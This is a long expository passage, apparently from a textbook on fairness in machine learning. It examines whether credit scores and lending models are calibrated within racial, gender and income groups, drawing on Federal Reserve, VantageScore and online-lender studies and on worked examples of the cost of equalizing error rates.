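A logistic regression with one weight for group and one for credit history gives these scores no matter how much data it is trained on. Both groups repay at 80 percent overall, so the weight for group is zero. Everyone's score is off by five percentage points, and at each score the groups' repayment rates differ by ten points. Adding a third weight, for the combination of group and credit history, would fix this.

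*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) describes how an analyst can start from any predictor and reach multicalibration without increasing the squared loss. Calibrating for many groups therefore does not have to reduce accuracy, but it may require a more complex model. This can be a drawback for lenders, who often value simplicity because they have to explain their decisions.

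Strong regularization has a similar effect. Analysts penalize large weights to stop a model from fitting random noise, but the penalty also shrinks real differences. In the example with repayment rates of 90 and 70 percent, a penalty that halved the difference between the groups' scores would give an aware model scores of 0.85 and 0.75, each wrong by 0.05. The L1 penalty, which Liu and colleagues used, can reduce a weight to exactly zero. If it does this to the weight on the only feature that identifies a group, the model becomes blind to group membership.

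Finally, a score calibrated on the training data may lose its calibration when the population changes. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) warns that developers may then have to recalibrate. Suppose a recession reduces repayment at a score of 0.9 to 85 percent in both groups. The score now understates risk, but it still satisfies sufficiency, and relabeling 0.9 as 0.85 corrects it for both groups. If repayment instead falls to 88 percent in group A and 80 percent in group B, perhaps because B's members have less secure jobs, the score is miscalibrated and also violates sufficiency.

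Selective labels can cause this kind of shift even in a stable economy, because lenders train models on accepted applicants and then use them to score all applicants. Suppose loan officers used to accept group B's applicants with short credit histories only after a reassuring interview, but accepted similar applicants from group A without one. In the lender's records, B's borrowers with short histories repay well. If the lender stops interviewing applicants, a model trained on those records would overestimate how many of B's new applicants with short histories will repay.

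## Whether real credit scores and lending models are calibrated within groups

Lenders in the United States generally leave race and sex out of their models, so whether their scores are calibrated by race or sex depends on the other information in each applicant's file. Checking calibration within groups requires each person's score, later repayment and group, and lenders rarely hold all three. Government and academic researchers have assembled such data a few times since 2007. Most of them have found that Black borrowers repay less often than White borrowers with the same score, so the scores understate the difference in repayment between the two groups.

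### The Federal Reserve's data from 2003 and 2004

For its 2007 report to Congress, the Federal Reserve obtained the credit records of 301,536 anonymous people from the credit bureau TransUnion, as of June 2003 and again 18 months later. The Social Security Administration supplied the race that people had reported when they applied for a Social Security card. Federal Reserve staff then worked out who had a serious delinquency between the two dates, such as a debt 90 days past due or a new account with a collection agency.

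*Classification* reanalyzes the published statistics for 174,047 of these people, of whom 133,165 were White, 18,274 Black, 14,702 Hispanic and 7,906 Asian. It plots the share of each group who avoided serious delinquency at each value of TransRisk, a TransUnion score. The textbook describes the four curves as "reasonably well aligned" and concludes that relabeling the scores would make them roughly calibrated by group.

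Federal Reserve staff used the same score and the same definition of delinquency but reached a less favorable conclusion. They calculated the delinquency rate of the whole population at each score, then compared each group with it. If Black people had performed like the whole population at the same scores, 60.3 percent would have had a serious delinquency, but 65.9 percent did. Black people also did worse than their scores predicted on all three scores and all five measures of delinquency that the staff examined. Asian people and married people did better than their scores predicted.

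The two readings are compatible because the chart covers such a wide range of delinquency rates that curves five or six points apart look close together. In the bottom 30 percent of scores, 78.4 percent of people had a serious delinquency, compared with 1.8 percent in the top 30 percent.

A gap of that size can still matter to a lender. Serious delinquency on new accounts, among people who opened one in the first six months, is closer to what a lender wants to predict. By that measure, 21.7 percent of Black borrowers had a serious delinquency, while their scores implied 18.3 percent. The earlier lender, which earns one unit on a good loan and loses six on a bad one, expects to earn 0.30 units on a loan to someone with a score of 0.9. If the true chance of repayment is 3.4 percentage points lower than the score implies, its expected earnings fall to 0.06 units.

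When the staff controlled for age, sex, marital status, neighborhood and an estimate of income, the gap for Black people fell from 5.6 points to 4.7. Differences in loan type, lender and interest rate explained almost none of the gap. The staff had no data on wealth or employment, which might have explained more.

For recent immigrants, by contrast, credit scores overstated risk. On one measure of new accounts, their delinquency rate was more than 25 percent lower than their scores implied. The Federal Reserve traced this to their short credit histories, which make their files look like those of young people, who tend to repay less reliably. A test for sufficiency would have detected this error, which kept good borrowers from getting credit.

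Another of the Federal Reserve's tests helps explain the racial gap. The staff built their own scoring model, then re-estimated it using people of only one race, so that no feature could gain weight by standing in for race. The scores hardly changed, and the staff concluded that none of the model's features served to any real degree as a proxy for race. This eases the concern that lenders use race indirectly, but it also means that the model had little way to correct for a racial difference in repayment that the credit file does not explain.

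### VantageScore and later delinquency

Bakker and colleagues have newer data and far more of it. In the May 2026 version of their paper, they identify race from the census responses of the people in their linked records. They compare each person's VantageScore 4.0 in 2016, on a scale from 300 to 850, with whether that person fell 90 or more days behind on any account by 2020. These are the results for people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650.

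| Group | Serious delinquency within four years | No serious delinquency |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 61% | 39% |
| Hispanic | 52% | 48% |
| American Indian and Alaska Native | 51% | 49% |
| White | 47% | 53% |
| Asian | 39% | 61% |

If the score satisfied sufficiency, every row would have the same delinquency rate. Instead, Black people were about 30 percent more likely than White people to become seriously delinquent, and about 55 percent more likely than Asian people. Black people also had higher delinquency rates than White people at other scores, and the pattern held among people with no late payments on their 2016 report.

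Like race, parental income and childhood county improved the forecast. Of people with a score of 650 whose parents were in the bottom fifth of the income distribution, 54 percent became seriously delinquent, compared with 43 percent of those with parents in the top fifth. At the same score, the rate was 55 percent for people who grew up in the counties with the worst repayment and 43 percent for those who grew up in the counties with the best. In each case the score understated the risk of delinquency for the less advantaged group.

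The 14-point gap between Black and White people does not show that calibration has worsened since the Federal Reserve's study. Bakker and colleagues followed people for four years rather than 18 months. They also compared Black people with White people, whereas the Federal Reserve compared Black people with the whole population. And at a score of 650, about half of people become delinquent, so groups can differ more than at a score where nearly everyone repays.

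The racial gap in delinquency among people with the same score is widest among the young. Black 25-year-olds were on average 23 percent more likely to become seriously delinquent than White 25-year-olds with the same score. At that age a credit file contains little repayment history, and differences in delinquency appear before the score can reflect them. The gap narrows by age 30 as credit files grow, then stays about the same after that.

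To check whether VantageScore's model was at fault, Bakker and colleagues made their own predictions from credit-file data. They found similar gaps, which they take as evidence that the problem lies in what credit files contain. The test is only suggestive, because their model was a simple logistic regression that combined VantageScore itself with balances on four kinds of debt, and a more flexible model trained on the full files might do better. But the result fits the Federal Reserve's finding that credit-file features reveal little about race.

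It is less clear how often lenders are misled. A person can make every loan payment and still count as delinquent in these data, because the most common source of serious delinquency among young adults is unpaid household bills, such as phone and electricity bills. Lenders may also have information that the score leaves out. Bakker and colleagues note that Blattner and Nelson found no such miscalibration among mortgage applicants, and suggest that mortgage lenders' further screening may remove it.

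### Why balance and calibration point in opposite directions

Bakker and colleagues also ran the comparison in reverse. They grouped people born between 1978 and 1985 by whether they became seriously delinquent between 2016 and 2020, then looked at each group's average score in 2016.

| | Everyone | No serious delinquency | Serious delinquency |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 681 | 735 | 591 |
| Black | 578 | 660 | 552 |
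| Hispanic | 635 | 699 | 582 |
| Asian | 721 | 752 | 617 |

Black people who avoided serious delinquency had started with scores 75 points lower, on average, than White people who did the same. Lenders typically class scores above 660 as prime, so the average White person in this column was well inside the prime range and the average Black person was just below it. The score was too harsh on Black people by this test, which is called balance, but too generous to them by the calibration test.

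Both results arise because the score reflects much, but not all, of the very large difference in repayment between the groups. Each group's overall average is a weighted average of its other two columns, so these averages imply that about 62 percent of White people avoided serious delinquency, compared with about 24 percent of Black people. Black people have lower scores even among those who repay because the score picks up much of this difference. They also repay less often than White people with the same score, because the score misses some of it.

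In the two-group example, a score can be too generous to group B by the calibration test and too harsh by the test that compares creditworthy applicants' average scores. A calibrated score gave those applicants an average of 0.85 in group A and 0.72 in group B. Suppose the lender's model adds 0.05 to the score of everyone in B. The score now overstates B's repayment by five percentage points, but B's creditworthy applicants still average only 0.77, eight points below A's. The two tests would disagree until the model overstated B's repayment by about 13 points, when the averages would be equal.

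A lender that corrected the five-point error would satisfy sufficiency but widen the gap in average scores among creditworthy applicants from eight points to 13. Correcting real scores would probably widen the gap between groups too. Bakker and colleagues estimate that if VantageScore included the predictive information in race, the difference between the average Black and White scores would rise from 100 points to about 130.

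They conclude that both kinds of bias are present, and that nobody could remove both without removing the underlying difference in delinquency. Their data do not show whether scores themselves affect repayment. If a low score leads to expensive credit, and expensive credit leads to missed payments, some people in the last column might have repaid had they started with a higher score. That would complicate both tests, since they take the observed outcome as given.

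### How ZIP codes hid the gap

Credit-scoring companies have tested for this problem and reported that they did not find it. VantageScore (2018) announced that VantageScore 4.0 showed no statistical bias toward minority groups. Siskin, Schmidt and Stephens (2021), in *Algorithmic Credit Scoring and FICO’s Role*, similarly describe the FICO score as free of "prediction bias". The companies also accept sufficiency as a standard, though not under that name. VantageScore (2023) calls it a critical requirement that people from different groups with the same or similar scores should not differ significantly in how often they default.

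The dispute is therefore about measurement. Credit files do not record race, so VantageScore (2022) used census data on each person's ZIP code as a proxy. Its analysts divided the scores into bands and used a chi-square test to check whether a group's default rate in each band fell outside the normal range.

Bakker and colleagues repeated the analysis with the same version of the score. They too found little sign of miscalibration when they inferred race from ZIP codes, but the gap appeared when they used the race people had reported to the census. They conclude that the ZIP code proxy is the main reason for the disagreement.

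Suppose, for example, that 61 percent of Black people with a score of 650 become delinquent, compared with 47 percent of everyone else with that score, and that these rates are the same in every ZIP code. An auditor has data from two ZIP codes but does not know anyone's race.

| | First ZIP code | Second ZIP code |
|---|---|---|
| People with a score of 650 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Share who are Black | 50% | 5% |
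| Delinquency rate | 54% | 47.7% |

The auditor counts each person in the first ZIP code as half Black and each person in the second as one-twentieth Black. The estimated delinquency rate for Black people is then

(500 × 54% + 200 × 47.7%) / 700 = 52.2%

and the same method gives 48.4 percent for everyone else. A real gap of 14 points has become an estimated gap of about four. The auditor has in effect mixed Black people's outcomes with those of their neighbors, and a test with a modest sample could easily dismiss what is left as chance.

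If delinquency at a given score depended only on where people lived, Black and non-Black neighbors with the same score would have had the same delinquency rate, and the proxy would have worked despite mixing them together. The proxy's failure shows that neighbors with equal scores differ in repayment by race, so adding ZIP code to the model would not by itself make the score calibrated.

For the Federal Reserve's report, staff ran some analyses twice, once with people's reported race and once with the racial makeup of their immediate neighborhood, usually a census block. On one measure of new accounts, Black borrowers' delinquency rate was 2.6 percentage points higher than their scores implied when the staff used reported race, but only 1.4 points higher when they used neighborhood data. Census blocks are much smaller than ZIP codes, so an auditor who uses ZIP codes will probably underestimate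 the gap even more.

### An audit of an online lender

A general-purpose credit score uses only the information in credit files. Online lenders often use much more, which might be enough to make a blind model calibrated. Coots and colleagues tested this with data from a large American platform for unsecured personal loans that automated all its approval and pricing decisions. The data included repayment records for 79,251 three-year loans from 2019 and every variable in the lender's own risk model.

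They first compared the profit on loans to each group. A lender that estimates risk accurately can charge riskier borrowers more, so in a competitive market its loans to each group should earn about the same return. If loans to one group earn less, the lender has probably set that group's interest rates too low for its risk. Comparing default rates instead would raise the inframarginality problem.

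Loans to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers earned between 8.3 and 8.8 percent a year, while loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7 percent. Loans to men earned 8.3 percent and loans to women 9.1 percent. Black borrowers and men therefore received relatively cheap credit for their level of risk, and women paid relatively too much.

Such differences could have innocent explanations. A cautious lender might accept lower returns on safer loans, but this lender's profit targets were among the highest for Black borrowers and men, whom it regarded as riskier. Black borrowers and men might also be better at shopping around and accept only bargains. Coots and colleagues tested this by estimating what returns would have been if every approved applicant had taken the first loan they asked for, and found the same differences.

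The platform withheld its risk score, so Coots and colleagues trained a substitute on the same variables, without race or gender. This blind model was well calibrated for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers and for men, but it clearly underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated the risk of women. They then trained an aware model that added estimates of each borrower's race and gender, and it was calibrated for every group.

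The aware model ranked borrowers hardly any better than the blind model. Their AUCs were 0.667 and 0.665, a difference well within the margin of error. This is not very surprising, because mistakes about a small group barely affect the average loss. Suppose the blind model understates the risk of Black borrowers, who are a tenth of all borrowers, by two percentage points. Correcting the error reduces the average squared loss by 0.1 × 0.02², or 0.00004, when the total loss is a little under 0.1.

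Coots and colleagues also estimated what would happen if the platform switched to the aware model, although fair lending law would not allow the switch.

| | Blind model's estimate of risk | Change in approval rate | Change in average interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Too low | −3 points | +0.8 points |
| White, Hispanic and Asian | About right | +1 point | Little change |
| Women | Slightly too high | +1.5 points | Little change |
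| Men | About right | −0.5 points | +0.3 points |

The evidence on calibration comes only from loans that the platform made, so it does not show how well the model would predict repayment among the people it rejected. The profit test also leaves out rejected applicants, so a lender could turn away creditworthy Black applicants at random, price its other loans fairly and still pass.

Race and gender are also estimated here. The platform inferred race from surnames and addresses, and gender from first names. Surnames add information that ZIP codes lack, but errors in the estimates can still obscure differences between groups. Coots and colleagues cite evidence that such methods may understate racial disparities, so the true miscalibration may be larger than they report.

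Coots and colleagues could check the substitute model's results against the interest rates the platform actually charged, which makes their use of a substitute less of a concern. At any given rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women defaulted slightly less often than men. If the platform sets rates mainly by risk, its own score must have errors in the same direction as the substitute's.

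A single lender's loans from one year cannot show how common the problem is, but the racial result agrees with those of the Federal Reserve and of Bakker and colleagues. For gender, Coots and colleagues cite a study of subprime borrowers in which credit scores also overestimated women's risk.

### What correcting the scores would change

These findings are consistent with the theory that unconstrained learning tends toward sufficiency, because the evidence suggests that neither credit files nor the online platform's larger set of variables revealed race well enough for the theory to predict sufficiency. Sufficiency described the platform's treatment of White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers well, but described its treatment of Black borrowers poorly.

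These results weaken Kozodoi and colleagues' objection that a sufficiency requirement would leave lending much as it is. On this platform, the requirement would have changed lending, and Black applicants would have borne most of the harm.

A three-point fall in the approval rate would deny loans to 30 more of every 1,000 Black applicants. Coots and colleagues do not estimate how many of these 30 would have repaid. Among the Black borrowers who got loans, 13.4 percent defaulted. If applicants close to the cutoff default twice as often, the correction would wrongly reject about 22 people who would have repaid and spare about eight a default. Approvals would rise slightly for White applicants, so if Black applicants already had the higher false negative rate, the gap between the two groups' rates would probably widen.

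A similar correction to VantageScore could affect many more people. Black people who avoided serious delinquency had an average score of 660, just short of prime. If including race lowered their scores by most of the extra 30 points, many who are now in the prime range would fall below it, even though they would go on to pay their bills.

Coots and colleagues think a lender could in principle avoid this without adding race, by finding new variables that predict repayment better for everyone, but they say it is unclear what those variables would be. They suggest that borrowers with the same income may differ in whether they have friends and relatives who can help in a bad month, which is hard for a lender to observe. Income itself would probably not be enough. Bakker and colleagues find that it explains at most 19 percent of the overall difference in delinquency between Black and White people,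 and that income and wealth together explain up to about a third.

Correcting a score can help the group with less access to credit. Women on the online platform and recent immigrants in the Federal Reserve's data were safer borrowers than their scores implied. A lender that calibrated its scores for these groups would approve more of their members, including some it now wrongly rejects.

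## Different repayment rates or poorer information: why error rates differ

A group may have a higher false negative rate because its repayment rate is lower, or because the lender has poorer information about it and so finds it harder to tell good risks from bad ones. Better data can fix the second problem, but if repayment rates differ, error rates will still be unequal even when the data on both groups is equally good.

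### Separating the two causes

In the two-group example, B's false negative rate is high because of its repayment rate. The score sorts B's members about as well as A's, with an AUC of 0.71 in B and 0.72 in A.

A hypothetical group C shows the effect of poor information alone. Its 1,000 applicants are exactly like A's, except that 400 of them have very short credit histories. Half of these 400 have a 90 percent chance of repaying and half have a 50 percent chance, but the lender cannot tell them apart. It gives them all a score of 0.7, their average repayment rate, so the score is still calibrated.

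| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment rate | 82% | 66% | 82% |
| AUC | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Accepted | 800 | 400 | 600 |
| PPV | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| False omission rate | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| False negative rate | 12.2% | 45.5% | 34.1% |

With its cutoff at 6/7, the lender rejects all 400 people with short histories, although 280 of them would have repaid. Calibration and PPV don't reveal that the lender sorts these people less well than it sorts A's applicants. If it could sort them equally well, it would accept 200 more people and earn about 60 units more, and C's false negative rate would fall to 12.2 percent.

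The lender can't improve as easily for group B, because it already distinguishes those who will repay from those who won't about as well in B as in A. To reject fewer of B's creditworthy applicants, it would have to lower its approval standard for B or predict repayment better for B than for A.

### Why equally good information is not enough

*Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty* (Reich, 2021) proves that when prediction is imperfect, creditworthy people in the group with the lower repayment rate can have an equal chance of acceptance only if at least one of two conditions holds. Either the group makes up a larger share of accepted applicants than of creditworthy ones, or the lender's decisions are more accurate for that group. In the two-group example, B has 45 percent of the creditworthy applicants but only 33 percent of the accepted ones. To give B the same false negative rate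 as A while keeping PPV at 90 percent, the lender would need 77 percent of its rejections in B to be correct, compared with 50 percent in A.

A simple model shows how the two causes interact. Suppose people's ability to repay follows a normal curve in each group, and the score is the best estimate of that ability from the available data. If the score captures a share γ of the variation in ability, people in group g with true ability a have an average score of

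(1 − γ) × μ + γ × a

where μ is the group's average ability. The less the lender knows, the closer each person's score is to the group average. Between two groups with the same γ, people of equal ability therefore differ in average score by 1 − γ times the difference in group averages. If the group averages are one unit apart and the score captures half the variation, the gap is half a unit. It would disappear if the groups had the same average or the lender had perfect information.

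Reich tested the effect of better data by using a US Census survey to predict whether people would pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills two years later. About 93 percent of people with more than a high school education paid, compared with 89 percent of the rest. A score based on assets, debt and income gave good payers in the less-educated group a lower chance of acceptance at every cutoff. Reich then rescored that group with many more variables, including food security and family structure, which reduced the mean squared error from 0.098 to 0.092. At many cutoffs this raised the acceptance rate of the group's good payers, though by less than lowering the group's cutoff would have. But when the simulated lender could choose new cutoffs to maximize its profit, better data usually helped them more.

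Reich warns that better data may help less when the lender's standards are low. In group C, it can even do harm. A lender that loses only twice as much on a bad loan as it earns on a good one breaks even at a repayment probability of 67 percent, so it would accept everyone in C. If it then learned which 200 people had only a 50 percent chance of repaying, it would reject them, and C's false negative rate would rise from zero to 12.2 percent.

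### An accounting identity

Elzayn and Goldin derive an equation that links a score's accuracy to its miscalibration and imbalance. For any score that is calibrated in the population as a whole,

net miscalibration + net imbalance = MSE × [P(G = 1 | Y = 1) − P(G = 1 | Y = 0)]

MSE is the score's mean squared error, and G is 1 for members of group 1 and 0 for members of the other group. The term in brackets is group 1's share of the people who would repay minus its share of those who would default.

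Net miscalibration is based on group 1's repayment rate minus group 0's at each score. Net imbalance is based on group 1's average score minus group 0's, calculated separately for people who would repay and people who would default. Each gap is weighted by the share of all applicants with that score or outcome, multiplied by both groups' shares of those applicants. Gaps therefore count most where there are many people from both groups.

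In the two-group example, the squared error averages 0.09 for the 1,200 applicants scored 0.9 and 0.25 for the 800 scored 0.5, so the MSE is 0.154. With B as group 1, the right side is 0.154 × (0.446 − 0.654), or −0.032, which matches the left side.

| | B minus A | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who would repay | −0.133 | 0.183 | −0.024 |
| Average score of people who would default | −0.131 | 0.059 | −0.008 |
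| Repayment rate at a score of 0.9 | 0 | 0.133 | 0 |
| Repayment rate at a score of 0.5 | 0 | 0.075 | 0 |
| Total | | | −0.032 |

The score is calibrated within groups, so the whole total is imbalance, and the minus sign means that B has the lower scores.

The proof starts from the covariance between repayment and group membership, Cov(Y, G). For a score R that is calibrated overall, this equals net miscalibration plus Cov(R, G). Cov(R, G) in turn equals net imbalance plus Cov(Y, G) × Var(R)/Var(Y), a term that arises because good payers have higher scores and the groups repay at different rates. Subtracting this term from Cov(Y, G) gives the right side of the identity, because the MSE of a calibrated score is Var(Y) − Var(R).

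A more accurate score has a smaller MSE and so a smaller total. Elzayn and Goldin therefore describe accuracy and fairness as complements, and they call the right side the "total unfairness budget". The name is somewhat misleading because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. Groups A and C have the same repayment rate, so their total is zero. Yet C's creditworthy applicants have a lower average score than A's (0.83 against 0.85), and C's would-be defaulters have a higher one (0.77 against 0.68). After weighting, these gaps are −0.004 and +0.004. The total does not reflect the lender's poorer information about C, even though the lender rejects nearly three times as many of C's creditworthy applicants as of A's.

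The identity also concerns average scores, which can move differently from error rates at a cutoff. Suppose the lender bought the data described earlier, which split the 600 applicants in B who score 0.5 into 300 who score 0.9 and 300 who score 0.1. The total would shrink but stay negative, at −0.022, even though B's false negative rate would fall to 4.5 percent, well below A's. The remainder comes from would-be defaulters in B, whom the lender can now identify more easily. Elzayn and Goldin also give a version for accept-or-reject decisions that uses error rates, but its measure of accuracy depends on the cutoff.

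The identity is a mathematical result, but experiments on four standard data sets, including the Broward County data and a set of German credit records, show that it is also a good approximation in samples of ordinary size. Adding features to the models shrank the total of miscalibration and imbalance roughly as the identity predicts, and shifted the split between the two. Among standard methods for making models fairer, those that reduced one kind of gap tended to increase the other. They often reduced accuracy too, which made the total larger.

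### How much noisier real scores are

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, measured the information gap among American mortgage applicants. They linked TransUnion credit records for 50 million people to marketing data, and used the names and addresses in that data to infer race and ethnicity. They checked how well VantageScore 3.0 predicted serious delinquency over the two years after each application. To include rejected applicants, they measured delinquency on credit cards, car loans and home-equity lines instead of mortgages. This substitute is imperfect, since only 35 percent of approved borrowers who fell behind on their mortgages were also 90 days late on one of these other debts.

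The score's AUC was 0.863 for non-minority applicants and 7 percent lower, at 0.805, for minority applicants. It was 0.868 for higher-income applicants and 9 percent lower, at 0.787, for the lowest-income quarter.

A group can have a lower AUC even if the lender's information about it is no poorer, because even a precise score has trouble ranking people who differ little in true risk. Blattner and Nelson therefore built a model of mortgage lending in which a credit score equals a person's true risk plus random noise. They estimated that the noise had a standard deviation 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. For low-income applicants, their estimates imply a ratio of only about 1.2. Low-income applicants also varied much less in true risk, which would help explain their low AUC.

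To estimate how much lenders know, the model uses the default rate of borrowers near the cutoff. If lenders knew nothing about risk, these marginal borrowers would default as often as other accepted borrowers. Blattner and Nelson identified marginal borrowers from loans that banks made shortly before regulators examined their lending in poorer areas, when banks tend to be more lenient. The default rate among these borrowers was 6.9 percent for minorities and 6.3 percent for others. The estimates are imprecise but consistent with lenders holding both groups to the same standard.

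Noise may also explain some of the miscalibration in real scores. In a group with a low repayment rate, a high score is more likely to be an error, so people with high scores repay less often than people with the same scores in other groups. Blattner and Nelson's simulations show that noise alone can produce this pattern. The May 2021 version of their paper reports similar miscalibration among mortgage applicants, although Bakker and colleagues cite their work as finding none.

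### Thin files

Blattner and Nelson attribute most of the information gap to credit files rather than to scoring methods, a conclusion they kept in a version dated June 2021. They trained three kinds of model on 364,979 applicants, using up to 219 variables. With their best-performing algorithm, the difference in AUC between minority and non-minority applicants was 0.047. The difference was 0.048 when they trained a separate model for each group and 0.046 when they gave both groups equal weight. Adding race and gender to Coots and colleagues' model likewise hardly changed how well it ranked borrowers.

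A thin file, one with few accounts or a short history, contains little information for predicting default. VantageScore had an AUC of 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14. It was also less accurate for people who had defaulted before and for those who had never had a mortgage. Blattner and Nelson sorted applicants' files into nine types based on thickness, past defaults and mortgages. Differences in the mix of these types accounted for about 46 percent of the AUC gap for minority applicants and 53 percent for low-income applicants.

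Having a thin credit file is only part of this. Thin files with no past default were about equally common among minority and non-minority applicants (14 and 15 percent), but those with a serious past default were much more common among minority applicants (24 percent against 11 percent).

The rest of the gap was largest among people who had never defaulted. Their first default may be harder to predict if their incomes are less stable. Blattner and Nelson also considered whether lenders outside the main credit bureaus held the missing information, but adding payday loan records did not narrow the gap.

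Some people have no credit score. In 2020, 2.7 percent of American adults had no credit record and another 9.8 percent had a record without a score, according to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Technical correction and update to the CFPB’s credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara, 2025). The report also corrects the bureau's earlier estimate of the share without a record in 2010 from 11 percent to 5.8 percent.

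### A better algorithm for the same files

Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, are more optimistic about what modeling can do. They used Experian files for a million households to train a model that combines a neural network with decision trees, then compared its rankings with those of a widely used credit score. The score and the model implied different risk categories for 41 percent of people, and later defaults generally supported the model. Among people with subprime scores, 44 percent defaulted overall, but only 17 percent of those whom the model moved up to the next category did.

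The model improved accuracy most for groups within which the standard score ranked borrowers poorly. Albanesi and Vamossy say this result contradicts Blattner and Nelson, who also compared a standard score with machine learning. The table shows how much lower the AUC was for each disadvantaged group than for everyone else.

| | Standard score | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Albanesi and Vamossy: minority | 0.062 | 0.029 |
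| Albanesi and Vamossy: low-income | 0.132 | 0.053 |
| Blattner and Nelson: minority | 0.055 | 0.047 |
| Blattner and Nelson: low-income | 0.086 | 0.077 |

Both pairs of researchers found that machine learning predicted better for every group and narrowed the gaps, but they disagree about how much. Their samples may explain some of the difference. Albanesi and Vamossy studied people with credit files in general, whereas the other pair studied mortgage applicants, who tend to have thicker files and higher scores.

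Albanesi and Vamossy also classified people as minority if they lived in a ZIP code where more than half of residents were Black or Hispanic. By this measure, minority consumers who did not default would rise by about two percentiles in the model's ranking, equivalent to 11 points on the credit score. Even if this estimate is right, the gain is much smaller than the 75-point difference that Bakker and colleagues found between Black and White people who avoided serious delinquency. In a smaller sample of mortgage borrowers whose race was on record, minority borrowers, including those who did not default, instead fell by about one percentile. Whether machine learning would raise minority borrowers' standing therefore depends on which sample is more reliable.

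### Data from bank accounts

Bank accounts show income, spending and savings, which credit files leave out. Zhao and Cochran (2025), in *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, tested this cash-flow data for the research organization FinRegLab. They predicted defaults on credit accounts opened in 2018 and 2019, then simulated a cautious lender that accepts applicants with an estimated default risk of up to 3 percent.

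| | AUC | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on credit files | 0.865 | 65.2% |
| Adding cash-flow data | 0.868 | 65.7% |
| Machine learning on credit files | 0.883 | 67.7% |
| Machine learning and cash-flow data | 0.885 | 68.2% |

Changing the algorithm helped much more than adding the new data. Predictions improved for every racial, ethnic and income group, so the results alone do not imply that the gaps between groups would close.

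The study may understate the value of cash-flow data for the people who need it most. Its sample contained few consumers with little or no credit history and was somewhat skewed toward those with high scores and incomes. Zhao and Cochran believe the gains would have been larger in a more representative sample, but they acknowledge that they cannot confirm this with their data.

### How much of the gap would remain

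Blattner and Nelson used their model to estimate what would happen if credit scores were as precise for disadvantaged applicants as for everyone else. They left each group's true risk unchanged but let lenders adjust their cutoffs until they broke even.

| | Approval rate now | With equal precision | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority applicants | 37.4% | 45.4% | 54.5% |
| Low-income applicants | 35.7% | 36.5% | 53.5% |

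For minority applicants, equal precision would close about half of the approval gap and reduce the model's rate of mistaken rejections from 9.7 to 6.0 percent. (A mistaken rejection here is one the lender would not have made had it known the applicant's true risk, so this is not the false negative rate.) For low-income applicants, approvals would hardly change and mistaken rejections would rise from 6.2 to 8.6 percent. The paper's abstract says that equal precision could roughly halve the disparities for disadvantaged groups, but for approval rates this is true only of minority applicants. The low-income estimates are also less reliable because the data on marginal low-income borrowers are weaker.

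The nine-point gap that remains for minority applicants reflects differences in risk, so equally precise scores for both groups cannot remove it. A lender could narrow it further by predicting better for minority applicants than for others, but none of these studies has found the data this would require. More accurate scores for everyone would also narrow the gap.

Part of the information gap may perpetuate itself. Blattner and Nelson suggest that people with uninformative files get less credit, and so have fewer chances to build a record that would help them. In group C, the lender rejects 280 people who would have repaid. If no one else lends to them, their files will be just as thin when they next apply. Blattner and Nelson conclude that better scoring methods may not be enough, and that some groups may need more opportunities to generate credit data.

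## What it costs to equalize error rates

A lender that cannot get better data can still equalize error rates by changing whom it accepts. This reduces its profit and can also hurt borrowers if many of the extra loans end in default.

### The price of each extra acceptance

In the two-group example, to lower group B's false negative rate from 45.5 percent to group A's 12.2 percent, the lender would have to accept about 439 more of B's applicants, each with a 50 percent chance of repaying. About 220 of them would default, and B's PPV would fall from 90 to 69 percent. The lender would then accept 84 percent of B's applicants and 80 percent of A's, although B's applicants repay less often. It would also accept 76 percent of B's would-be defaulters, compared with 44 percent of A's, so the gap in false positive rates would reverse.

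The lender could instead reject more of A's applicants, or change its decisions for both groups until each error rate is the same in both. The table compares these options under the earlier assumption that the lender earns one unit on a repaid loan and loses six on a default.

| | Loans to A | Loans to B | Defaults | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single cutoff | 800 | 400 | 120 | 360 |
| Equal false negative rates, by rejecting more of A | 497 | 400 | 90 | 269 |
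| Equal false negative rates, by accepting more of B | 800 | 839 | 340 | −738 |
| Both error rates equal | 598 | 546 | 173 | −65 |

The second row is so much cheaper than the third because of what each creditworthy applicant costs. At a score of s, the lender has to make 1/s loans on average to reach one person who repays. It earns one unit from that person and loses six on each of the other 1/s − 1 loans, so the net cost is

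6 × (1/s − 1) − 1 = 6/s − 7

Accepting applicants with a score of 0.5 loses the lender five units for each creditworthy applicant among them. Rejecting applicants with a score of 0.9 loses it a third of a unit for each creditworthy applicant turned away. Narrowing the gap in error rates by one percentage point therefore costs 33 units if the lender accepts more of B, but only 2.7 units if it rejects more of A.

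Equalizing both error rates is harder still. The combination in the last row does so but loses 65 units. With these scores, every other combination that equalizes both rates also loses money, so the lender's best way to comply would be to make no loans.

These costs are high partly because the score is crude. A lender with a finer score can start with the applicants just below its cutoff, on whom it loses the least. Suppose a new score splits each group's applicants at 0.5 evenly between 0.7 and 0.3. Both values are below the cutoff of 6/7, so a single cutoff still gives the same decisions and error rates. But to lower B's false negative rate to 12.2 percent, the lender would accept all 300 of B's applicants at 0.7 and only 32 of those at 0.3. It would lose 454 units on these loans, compared with 1,098 under the cruder score. About 112 of the new borrowers would default, and B's PPV would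 be 79 percent.

The cost rises steeply as the gap nears zero. The 300 loans at 0.7 lose 330 units and bring B's false negative rate down to 13.6 percent. The last 32 loans lose another 124 units and lower the rate by less than one and a half points. A lender can therefore remove much of a gap for a good deal less than the cost of removing all of it.

### Cutoff rules on the Federal Reserve's scores

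*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* estimates the cost using the Federal Reserve's data on TransRisk credit scores for Asian, Black, Hispanic and White people. Lenders commonly required a score of 620 for prime loans. At that score, 18 percent of people defaulted, meaning they fell 90 days behind on at least one account.

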